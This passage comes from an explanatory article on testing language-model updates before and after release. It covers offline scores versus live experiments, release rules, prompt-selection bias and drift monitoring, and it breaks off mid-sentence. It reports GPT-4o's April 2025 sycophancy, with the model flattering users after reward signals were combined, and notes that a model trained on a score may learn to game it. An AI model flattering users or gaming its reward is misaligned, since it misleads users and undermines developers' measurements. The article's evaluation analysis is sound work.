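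Clicks may not reflect a loss of quality. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault in LinkedIn's search that raised the share of poor matches among the top ten results by 40% in a week. LinkedIn's closest measure of user behaviour, the ratio of jobs dismissed to jobs applied for, barely moved. LinkedIn found the problem by using a model judge to score samples of live results. It also uses this judge to compare the groups in its live experiments. The shop could do the same if it checks that the judge is equally accurate on A and B.

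Return visits are hard to interpret because someone may come back to a chatbot because it was useful, out of habit or because the last answer was wrong. If the chatbot handles product returns, a customer writing again an hour later is usually a bad sign. Retention, the share of customers who stay over months, is closer to what a business wants, but it also depends on prices and delivery and takes too long to measure for most decisions about models.

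### How often live experiments reject a change

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result, although about 64% teach it something valid, such as that a change does harm. It also reports that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to protect secondary metrics such as session length, crash rates and retention. According to Spotify, no offline evaluation had flagged the problems that led to these rollbacks.

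These figures cover product changes in general, so they don't show how often a new language model fails. The rollback rate also depends on how many guardrails a company has and how strict they are, and some rollbacks are probably false alarms. Even so, most ideas at a company with experienced teams don't produce a win, and the shop has no reason to assume that B will do better.

A low success rate also means that a larger share of the declared wins are false. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 ideas are real improvements. With 80% power and a 2.5% chance of declaring a useless change better, the company will find about 80 real wins and 22 false ones. If managers check the results daily for two weeks and stop at the first good one, the number of false wins rises to about 100, roughly as many as the real ones.

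### Whether offline gains carry over

The simplest way to check whether offline scores predict live results is to compare them for changes tested both ways. Chen and colleagues did this for models in OpenHands. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users' average rating was 7.8% lower with GPT-5. Across the seven kinds of task, the correlation between the benchmark gap and the ratings gap was weakly negative. For an earlier pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 0.66. With only seven points, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The stronger evidence is that users rated GPT-5 lower overall despite its better scores on most benchmarks.

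Nubank had more success with tests built for its own product. Among versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, those with lower offline failure rates generally got higher satisfaction scores. The two best versions cut failures by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by about 37 points. Another version improved little on either measure. But the first version could only search for information or transfer the customer, while later ones could track and replace cards. The effects of such large changes are easier to predict than which of two similar models will do better. The bank also used offline scores to reject unpromising versions, so it never learned how customers would have rated them.

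Nubank's other agents show that the size of an offline gain can be a poor guide to the size of a live one. For an agent that helps people with debts, offline failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40 points. For one that explains credit limits, two kinds of offline failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5 points. The agents had different tests and starting points, so these changes aren't directly comparable.

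### Three links between a test and an experiment

The most detailed attempt to predict live results comes from Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, wanted to know which versions of a chat assistant deserved a place in the company's limited schedule of experiments. They describe three links, each of which has to hold:

- **Label to outcome.** A model can only learn to predict something that past records contain. Meta used whether a user came back for a new session within six hours. The experiments measured the change in engagement over seven days, so the label had to be a good stand-in for that.
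- **Scorer to behaviour.** Meta trained a classifier to predict the label from a conversation and the assistant's reply. It learned from replies by existing assistants, but it had to respond sensibly to replies by new ones.
- **Test set to experiment.** Each version answered the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations, and the classifier scored the replies. The prompts, and the way Meta turned the scores into a forecast, had to preserve the differences that would appear among real users.

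A later step can't correct a mistake in an earlier one. If the shop trained a scorer to predict which customers come back, the scorer would learn to reward responses that leave problems unsolved, and careful sampling would not fix that.

To turn scores into forecasts, Meta fitted a formula to past experiments:

predicted change = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)

Each z is a fact known before the experiment, each β is its weight, and d adjusts for the experiment's length. One z is the difference in classifier scores, which Li and colleagues call the raw score. Another is the capability tier, a rough label for whether the candidate model is stronger than the current one, weaker, or about the same.

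### How Meta scored agreement

Li and colleagues compared decisions instead of exact numbers. An experiment counts as showing a rise or a fall only if its confidence interval excludes zero. In the same way, the offline score makes a "call" only if its own interval excludes zero, and otherwise it abstains. A call is correct if the experiment shows a significant change in the same direction. The summary measure is

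F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + all significant live changes)

which is 100% only if the score calls every significant change correctly and makes no other calls.

The researchers froze the formula and then applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, 68 of which showed significant changes. The calibrated score made 75 calls, and 58 were correct:

F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

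None of the calibrated score's calls was in the wrong direction, but 17 were for comparisons with no significant live change, and it missed ten changes. The raw score reached only 34.3%, with 31 calls in the wrong direction.

### How much of the gain came from the tiers

The average hides a large difference between two kinds of comparison:

| Comparisons | Score | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
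|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in different tiers (35) | Raw | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| | Calibrated | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Models in the same tier (78) | Raw | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| | Calibrated | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

When the models came from different tiers, the raw score almost always ranked them in the wrong order, and the formula corrected the order. Within a tier, the formula gained only 3.7 points. Resampling whole experiments gave a range of zero to 11.1 points for this gain, so the formula may not help within a tier.

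In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, also from after the freeze, the correction came from the formula's tier term. The raw score predicted the wrong direction in all 22 comparisons between models in different tiers. The formula corrected all of them, but they were wrong again when the tier term was removed. Only one of the 68 comparisons within a tier showed a significant live change. The calibrated score missed it and predicted changes in 12 others.

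Much of the headline result therefore comes from identifying the stronger model, which a company can do without running a test. Meta mostly wants to use the score to choose between versions of the same model or wordings of its instructions, and these are usually in the same tier. In same-tier comparisons, about 60% of the score's predictions (25 of 42) matched a significant live change. That is useful for deciding what to test next but too unreliable for a release decision.

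The researchers calculated every forecast before users saw the new versions, and they reported the weak result within tiers. But they chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after the outcomes were known. Many of the 113 comparisons also shared a control group, so that count overstates the independent evidence. With the eight experiments weighted equally, the average F1 is 63.0% for the calibrated score and 16.0% for the raw one.

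The score was meant to predict engagement, which Li and colleagues say is not the same as users' welfare. Even a score that predicted engagement perfectly would favour an assistant that keeps people talking for no good reason. Meta's researchers therefore advise against using the score to approve a launch.

### Choosing the right moment and continuing the conversation

Meta also tested how to choose the prompts. Many moments in a conversation, such as a greeting, reveal little about an assistant. A model judge read past conversations and looked for critical turns, where the next reply could change the user's progress and a stronger assistant would probably do better than a weaker one. With 100 such prompts, F1 was 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for 100 random prompts from the same pool. The advantage shrank to 15 points with 500 prompts and three with 1,000. (These figures use a more lenient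 version of F1, so they aren't comparable with the 81.1%.)

The other idea was to let a simulated user continue the conversation after the assistant's reply. With 1,000 critical prompts, three simulated turns raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%, but eight turns raised it only to 76.2%. Adding turns also seemed more efficient than adding prompts. Using 250 prompts with three extra turns gave 79.8%, while scoring one reply to each of 5,000 prompts gave 77.6% and took five times as much scoring.

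These results are tentative because the researchers picked the best settings on the same 130 comparisons they used to measure them. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three extra turns gained 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. In the batch of 90 where the raw score had failed, continuing the conversations produced at most one correct call. OpenAI's researchers also found little benefit from simulating several turns when forecasting failure rates. The shop could try critical turns when it can evaluate only a few hundred items, but they can't replace its random sample.

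### Choosing what to test, and when to skip the experiment

Offline scores may produce a good shortlist even when they are too weak to pick a winner. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 versions of a promotional email at Meta on 5.1 million recipients. People wrote ten of the versions, and a language model wrote the other 40. A scorer trained on past experiments ranked all 50. The version it ranked first finished 43rd in the live test, but its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human-written one.

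The researchers sensibly conclude that offline scores should be used to pick candidates, and live experiments to choose among them. But the ranking was weaker than five out of six suggests, because a random 30 of the 50 versions would contain at least five of those six about 22% of the time. The scorer's top ten contained none of them, so a company that kept only those ten would have missed all six.

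When there are many candidates, an experiment can be designed to show the bad ones less often. Meta sent all 50 emails equally often at first, then moved traffic towards those that were doing well. In a simulation based on the results, this reduced the loss from showing people weaker emails by about 65% compared with equal groups. With only two candidates, equal groups are simpler, and changing the split midway makes the analysis harder.

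Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that before a company can skip the live experiment, it needs a record of past changes showing that gains in the offline score went with gains in the live outcome. A judge that agrees with people about individual replies isn't enough. Noise in both measurements can hide the relationship between offline and live gains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the offline effects explain 60% of the variation in the live effects, but appear to explain only 24% when both are measured with noise.

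For an invented support agent with that relationship, Schultzberg works out a rule that limits the risk of a wrong decision to 10%. The company can release a change without a live experiment if its offline score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, and drop it if the score falls by at least 3.02. The 80% of changes that fall between these thresholds still need a live experiment. The rule assumes that the company knows the relationship exactly and that the next change resembles earlier ones. It can also fail if the judge treats the old and new versions differently.

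A company that stops testing its most promising changes will not notice if such changes stop helping customers. Schultzberg therefore recommends still sending a random share of them to a live experiment.

When Schultzberg applied the method to 183 real tests of news headlines, the offline effects explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, and the rule sent every headline to a live test. The judge scored how informative the headlines were, which may have little to do with whether people click on them, so a judge that scored something closer to clicks might have done better. The shop has no records of past changes, unlike the invented support agent, which had 200, so it has to run the live experiment on B.

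## Deciding whether to release, and what to change in the model

Once the live experiment ends, the shop will have results from several tests, and they may conflict. The shop therefore fixes its release rule, like its choice of primary metric, before it sees the results. It will release B only if all four conditions hold:

1. B solves at least three percentage points more problems than A, and the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero.
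2. On each guardrail, the whole interval for the change lies within the non-inferiority margin.
3. B commits no severe failure in any test, such as revealing another customer's address. This limit is absolute, so it doesn't matter whether A does the same.
4. The head of support, who reads 100 of B's conversations, doesn't block the release. She may do so for reasons that no metric covers, but she has to write them down.

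*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a similar rule used at Spotify. At least one success metric has to improve significantly, and every guardrail has to stay within its margin. No metric may get significantly worse, and checks on the experiment itself, such as whether the groups are the expected sizes, must find no problems.

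Every extra guardrail raises the chance that a good change fails, so Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable risk of rejecting a good change among the tests. The shop has one primary metric and three guardrails, so 80% power overall requires 95% power for each test, which takes about 65% more data than 80% power would.

### Setting margins from the cost of each error

A margin is affordable if the shop would still benefit from B with every guardrail at its limit. The minimum gain of three points is worth $3,600 a month. Here is what the margins could cost, using the shop's rough estimates:

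| Guardrail | Margin | Extra cases a month | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong money | 0.5 points of 20,000 conversations | 100 | $15 | $1,500 |
| Wrongful refusal | 1 point of 20,000 permitted requests | 200 | $5 | $1,000 |
| Giving way | 2 points of 1,000 mistaken objections | 20 | $15 | $300 |

The total is $2,800, so the shop would still gain $800. If the total had exceeded $3,600, the shop would have needed tighter margins or a larger minimum gain.

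GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes using a language model to remove false alarms from a tool that looks for passwords and keys left in code by accident. Hiding a real key can do more harm than showing a developer one more false alarm, so the team looked for the version that removed the most false alarms without lowering the share of real keys caught by more than a preset limit. In offline tests, that version cut false alarms by 95% while staying within the limit.

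A single weighted score would be simpler, but it can hide a serious loss. Suppose the shop gives resolution a weight of 60%, and avoiding wrong promises and avoiding wrongful refusals 20% each:

| | Resolution | Wrong money | Wrongful refusal | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 2% | 4% | 88.0 |
| Another candidate, C | 88% | 6% | 2% | 91.2 |

C scores higher, although it makes three times as many wrong promises. The extra wrong promises would cost $12,000 a month, while C's improvements would save $9,200. Weights based on costs would correct the ranking in this example, but a large enough gain in resolution would still outweigh a leaked address.

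### Applying the rule to model B

Suppose the shop gets these results, with the primary metric from the live experiment and the guardrails from offline tests:

| Condition | A | B | Change (95% interval) | Required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 82% | 86% | +4.0 points (2.0 to 6.0) | At least +3, interval above 0 | Pass |
| Wrong money | 2.0% | 2.2% | +0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | Interval below +0.5 | Inconclusive |
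| Wrongful refusal | 4.0% | 3.6% | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.7) | Interval below +1 | Pass |
| Giving way | 10% | 8% | −2.0 (−4.5 to 0.5) | Interval below +2 | Pass |
| Severe failures | None | None | – | None | Pass |
| Head of support | – | No objection | – | No objection | Pass |

Most of B's gain came from complaints about late parcels, which rarely involve refunds. The shop has four choices:

| Choice | In favour | Against |
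|---|---|---|
| Release B | The gain is worth $4,800 a month, and even a 0.6-point rise in wrong promises would cost only $1,800 | The shop would be dropping its own rule because it liked the result |
| Collect more data | The question has an answer, and more refund conversations would probably settle it | Customers wait longer for a model that is probably better |
| Restrict B | B could take the complaints about late parcels while A keeps the refunds | Some customers ask for a refund only halfway through |
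| Retrain or adjust B | This could lower the rate of wrong promises | It creates a new candidate that needs new tests, and nothing yet shows that B has a fault |

The best choice is probably to restrict B while collecting more data. The inconclusive result came from 1,600 conversations, half of them about refunds. If B's true rise is 0.2 points, the shop needs about 6,000 conversations for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 0.5 points. It should plan this extension in advance and use the stricter limits of a sequential test. Otherwise, testing a second time would raise the chance of passing a model whose true rise is exactly 0.5 points from 2.5% to about 4.5%.

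The case for releasing B immediately is stronger than it may look, because the shop would benefit overall at every value in the interval. If the managers are convinced by this argument, they should write a rule for the next candidate that allows a wider margin when the gain is larger. Retraining would make sense if the whole interval for wrong promises were above 0.5.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

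OpenAI faced a harder decision in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, scored well on the company's metrics but some of its testers had doubts.

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes to incorporate memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

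*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers then made many versions of the model and tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores in a live experiment. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to flatter users and keep them talking, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.

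OpenAI's own account describes a vaguer warning. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on tests. The accounts agree that OpenAI had a warning and decided to launch because the metrics were good. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for models discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

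The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

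The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also too sycophantic, judging by chief executive Sam Altman's public comments. The company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This is a good reason to set absolute limits as well as margins, since a candidate can be "not worse" than a current model that is already bad.

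OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the live experiment looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company also used the new measurements in training, with a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live experiments, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live figures are more convincing, because a model trained on a score may learn to get better scores without improving as much in real use. But the live figures have the same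 weakness if OpenAI used a similar grader to produce them.

### Turning a warning into a test

The GPT-4o case shows that testers can notice a fault that every metric misses, but not that their impressions are usually right. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People also remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't. A company can find out how reliable its testers are by recording every warning, including those it overrules, and checking later whether each came true.

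METR's programmers, though, were estimating the size of an effect, which people do badly without measurements, whereas OpenAI's testers were pointing out a kind of behaviour that nobody had measured. A warning like theirs is a good reason to delay a release until someone has built a test, which needn't take long. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* mentions that an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had already made a sycophancy test by then.

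*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates much of the work of testing models for a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour and can add example conversations. Language models then invent situations that might provoke it, play the user, and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers took only a few days to produce tests of four behaviours, including sycophancy towards deluded users, and results for 16 models. On 40 conversations that people also scored, the best scoring model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The measured rates depend heavily on which model plays the user, so they are better for comparing two models than for forecasting how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

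Suppose the shop's head of support feels that B is "too keen to please". On the first day, she picks ten conversations that bothered her and writes down what they have in common, perhaps that B praises customers' mistaken claims before correcting them. Over the next two days, staff write 200 situations that might provoke this, agree on an acceptable rate, then run both models and score the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If B does it in 20% of situations and A in 10%, and the models differ on 20% of them, the interval for the gap is about 4 to 16 points, which is precise enough to confirm a serious problem. If the models do about equally well, the head of support can still block the release, but she should explain what the test missed.

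### From failures to changes

An average score doesn't show what to fix, so someone has to read the failures and group them by cause. GitHub sorts them by whether the model, prompt, input, pipeline, dataset or label was at fault. Suppose B fails 140 of 1,000 offline conversations, and the shop's staff sort the failures like this:

| Likely cause | Failures | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The search tool returned the wrong part of the policy | 45 | The tool |
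| The instructions were vague or contradictory | 35 | The prompt |
| B had the right policy but still promised too much or gave way | 30 | The training data or reward |
| The answer key was wrong | 18 | The test |
| The policy itself was unclear | 12 | The policy |

If a model hasn't learned how to do something, the natural fix is to train it on new examples. If it can do it but training rewarded another behaviour more, as with GPT-4o's flattery, the developer should change the reward. The shop can't retrain a rented model, but it could report those 30 failures to the supplier and use its own software to block refunds that the policy doesn't allow. More instructions might also help, though OpenAI notes that they affect a model's outputs less than further training does.

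As in a live experiment, the shop should test one change at a time. Girme and colleagues first vary the prompt with the model fixed, then vary the model with the prompt fixed, and finally vary how the model is served. However, OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each looked good alone but caused trouble together, so a team should also test the combined version and then remove one change at a time. Suppose B resolves 84% of conversations with new instructions and a new search tool, 87% without the new instructions, and 80% without the new tool. The shop should keep the tool and drop the instructions, even if the instructions helped A.

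Each failure that the shop fixes should become a regression test, which staff rerun after every change to the prompt, model or tools. Each test should be run several times. If B still gets a "fixed" case wrong 30% of the time, it has a 70% chance of passing a single run but only a 17% chance of passing five in a row. Testing a few reworded versions of the case shows whether the fix works beyond the original wording.

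### When a better prompt lowers the score

Even sensible-looking instructions can cause regressions. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several prompts on two small open models. The tasks were extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied sources with citations, and following instructions about matters such as length. Each task had 30 cases, and these are the numbers passed:

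| Model and task | Original prompt | General rules added to the request | Full "improved" instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, citations | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |

The same general rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its citation score from 26 to 9. A team that tested only extraction would have adopted the rules. With 30 independent cases, the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be due to chance, but Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be due to chance.

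The study is small, and Commey generated many of the cases from templates, so they aren't fully independent. The citation checks looked only for source markers and expected words, so they don't show whether a source supports the answer. Larger models may also be less sensitive to such rules. The results are still a good reason to rerun every test after changing a prompt, including tests for tasks the change wasn't meant to affect.

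### Picking the best of many versions

Picking the best of many prompts also inflates its score, which is why the shop keeps a held-out set. The size of the effect depends on how many versions compete. Suppose the shop writes 20 versions of its instructions, each with a true success rate of 82%, and tests them on the same 400 items. The standard error of each score is 1.9 points. If the errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score 1.87 standard errors above the truth on average:

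82 + 1.87 × 1.9 ≈ 85.6%

The winner's apparent gain of more than three points is pure luck. If the versions' scores had a correlation of 0.7, the winner's score would average about 84%.

Public rankings have the same bias, known as the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it inflated the top scores on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified tied at 79.2%, which the paper estimates was 0.9 points too high. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Developers can increase the bias by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated the Chatbot Arena ranking and found that testing 20 versions added about 50 points to the best score.

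Automated prompt-writing makes it easy to select prompts repeatedly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep a new version if it scored better on a reused set of items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser, using 16 items and starting from a program that was already good. The gain measured by GEPA's scores was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

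Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items not used in the selection removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about six points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't reliably help. The shop's held-out final set serves the same purpose as those 64 items and is large enough to detect a gain of three points.

If the shop wants to compare several finalists without using up that set, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests fixing the shortlist and using a separate pool of items. The tester repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one part to decide how much weight each finalist gets, and scores the weighted mix on the other. The average score estimates how well this way of choosing works on new items, rather than how well one winner happened to do.

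### Choosing between small training runs

Companies that train their own models also use test scores to decide what to train on. A full-size run is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so developers train small models on different collections of text and pick the collection that produces the best scores. This works only if the collections rank in the same order when used to train large models.

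*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, examined which benchmarks are good for such choices. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies across the last few checkpoints (saved versions) from its training run, divided by that model's average score. For example, if models trained on different data collections score between 30% and 42%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across its last checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 12/1.5, or 8.

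The researchers used models of up to 750 million parameters, trained on 25 collections of text, to predict the ranking of billion-parameter models. For each benchmark, they counted how often the smaller models put a pair of collections in the same order as the billion-parameter models. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in this agreement across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated with it.

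They then tested three ways to improve the ratio:

- Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark. The 16 subjects with the best ratios in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, gave 2.6 points more agreement than the full set. Many of the noisiest subjects contained wrongly labelled questions.
- Averaging the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. This raised agreement on the average of 30 tasks from 68.9% to 71.3%.
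- Measuring how probable the model finds the correct answer, instead of whether it produces it. The researchers take the negative logarithm of that probability and divide it by the answer's length in bytes. This improved agreement on 90% of the benchmarks.

The third method helps most on tasks that small models nearly always fail, because the models' scores can improve before they get any answers right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreement between models of 150 million and a billion parameters rose from 46%, slightly below chance, to 77%.

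The largest models in these ranking tests were small by current standards, so the best benchmarks may be different for a leading developer. A team that selects subjects by their ratios should check the selection on models it didn't use to choose them, or it may again be picking subjects that looked good by chance. A benchmark that ranks training runs consistently may still measure the wrong thing, so the shop couldn't replace its refund conversations with MMLU subjects just because MMLU scores are less noisy.

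## Detecting faults after release

Suppose the extra refund conversations clear B, and the shop decides to give it to everyone. B can still go wrong later, because the supplier, the returns policy or the customers may change. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few validated methods. The shop has five instruments, and each misses something:

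| Instrument | What it catches best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout with a comparison group | Common faults in the new version, before most customers meet them | Faults that are rare or start later |
| Fixed items run on the live system at intervals | Changes in the model, instructions, tools or servers | Problems with requests that aren't in the set |
| Scored samples of real conversations | A rise in known faults, whatever the cause | Rare faults, and kinds nobody has defined |
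| Customers' reports | Faults nobody thought to test for | Faults that customers don't notice or don't mind |
| A small group kept on the old version | Gaps between the versions that open up slowly | Faults that affect both versions |

### Raising B's share in steps

The shop might give B to 10% of customers for three days, to 50% for a week and then to 95%, keeping 5% on A. Half its customers had B during the experiment, but the shop starts small again because the release can introduce new faults, such as a wrong setting. Before each increase, the shop compares B's customers with A's over the same days. If it compared them with last month's customers instead, it might blame B for problems caused by a postal strike.

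At about 667 conversations a day, the first step covers 200 conversations. By the rule of three, a fault that doesn't appear in those 200 could still affect up to 1.5% of conversations. The second step covers about 2,300 and lowers that limit to 0.13%. Some faults take time to develop, so each step should have a minimum length, which engineers call a soak period. The shop also has to keep A ready to take over and decide beforehand which results would make it switch back.

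The 5% who stay on A have about 1,000 conversations a month. If 5% of conversations fail, a month's data gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about two percentage points between A and B. This comparison is too slow to serve as an alarm, but it helps explain a rise in failures. If A and B get worse together, the cause is probably something they share, such as the search tool or the customers.

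### A changed system or changed customers

Fixed items don't change, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the system or the scoring. Rescoring some stored replies shows whether the judge has changed. Scores on a sample of real conversations also depend on what customers are asking.

Suppose refunds rise from 10% of conversations to 25%, while B's success rate falls from 76% to 72% on refunds and from 83% to 82% on everything else. The overall rate falls from 82.3% to 79.5%. With the old mix, it would have fallen only to 81%. The new mix therefore accounts for 1.5 points, and worse results within the two groups account for 1.3. Those worse results could still be due to customers bringing harder refund cases. If B does as well as ever on the fixed items, harder cases are the more likely explanation, unless B has a fault that affects only requests the fixed items don't cover.

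A company that rents its model from a provider also has to watch for unannounced changes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites developers' reports from March 2023 that GPT-4 had started to follow instructions and write code differently, with no announced update. Ordinary software alarms count failed requests, so they miss answers that are fluent but wrong.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They compared each day's averages with the next day's and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for rerunning 100 algebra questions. The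 method also detected smaller changes that the researchers had deliberately made to models.

No supplier confirmed any of the suspected changes, and only 23% of the responding services on one large marketplace supply the probabilities. The method also can't distinguish an improvement from a fault. It is best used to decide when to run the full set of fixed items.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a tool for customer-service chatbots that reruns all its tests every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the tool drafts new instructions for a person to review. This rule will raise many false alarms, because with 200 tests that each pass 99% of the time, at least one will fail on 87% of days. A business using the tool should rerun a failed test several times before anyone rewrites the instructions.

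*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both old and fresh items and counting how often the type of outcome changes, for example from a refund to a handover. This helps reviewers choose which conversations to read, but it misses errors that leave the type of outcome unchanged, such as a wrong deadline in a reply to a question that the system answered both before and after the update.

### How long an alarm takes

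Suppose the shop scores 400 conversations a day for unsupported claims, and 5% normally fail. A common rule raises an alarm when the day's rate is more than three standard errors above normal:

limit = 0.05 + 3√(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.083

If the true rate of bad answers is 5%, an alarm that goes off when the measured daily rate exceeds 8.3% gives a false alarm about once every 16 months. But if the true rate rises to 7%, the measured rate exceeds 8.3% on only about 14% of days. The alarm then takes a week on average to go off, and in that time about 90 extra customers get a bad answer. There is a 12% chance that it doesn't go off within two weeks.

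Scoring all 667 conversations lowers the limit to 7.5% and the average wait to three and a half days. A larger company that scored 1,600 a day would have a limit of 6.6% and cross it on about 70% of days.

The shop can also detect the rise sooner with the same 400 conversations by adding up small excesses from day to day. In the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, z is the day's distance from the normal rate in standard errors, here (rate − 5%)/1.09%, and

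today's sum = yesterday's sum + z − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

The alarm goes off when the sum passes 5. A day at 7% has a z of 1.83 and adds 1.33, so four such days in a row are enough, although none of them would cross the ordinary limit. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives average waits for measurements that follow a bell curve:

| True rise | Three-standard-error limit | Cumulative sum |
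|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 days | 465 days |
| 1 standard error (to 6.1%) | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2 standard errors (to 7.2%) | 6.3 days | 4.0 days |
| 3 standard errors (to 8.3%) | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

The ordinary limit detects large rises slightly faster, so it makes sense to use both the limit and the sum. Just after a release or a repair, the shop can start the sum at 2.5 instead of zero, which cuts the time to detect the smallest rise in the table from 10 days to about six.

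These figures hold only if the normal rate is steady. If Mondays are always worse, the shop will get false alarms on Mondays unless it compares them with other Mondays. Errors by the shop's judge also slow detection, because they make a true rise of two points appear as only 1.6.

An alarm needs a planned response. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several, including an audit, human review, a fallback and suspension of one feature. The shop could send all refund requests to staff while it runs the fixed items and looks for the cause.

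### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that no such alarm caught. Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025, but the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation late that month and found three bugs in the systems that run its models.

The first bug, from 5 August, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16%. The second bug, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. An older workaround had hidden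 this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

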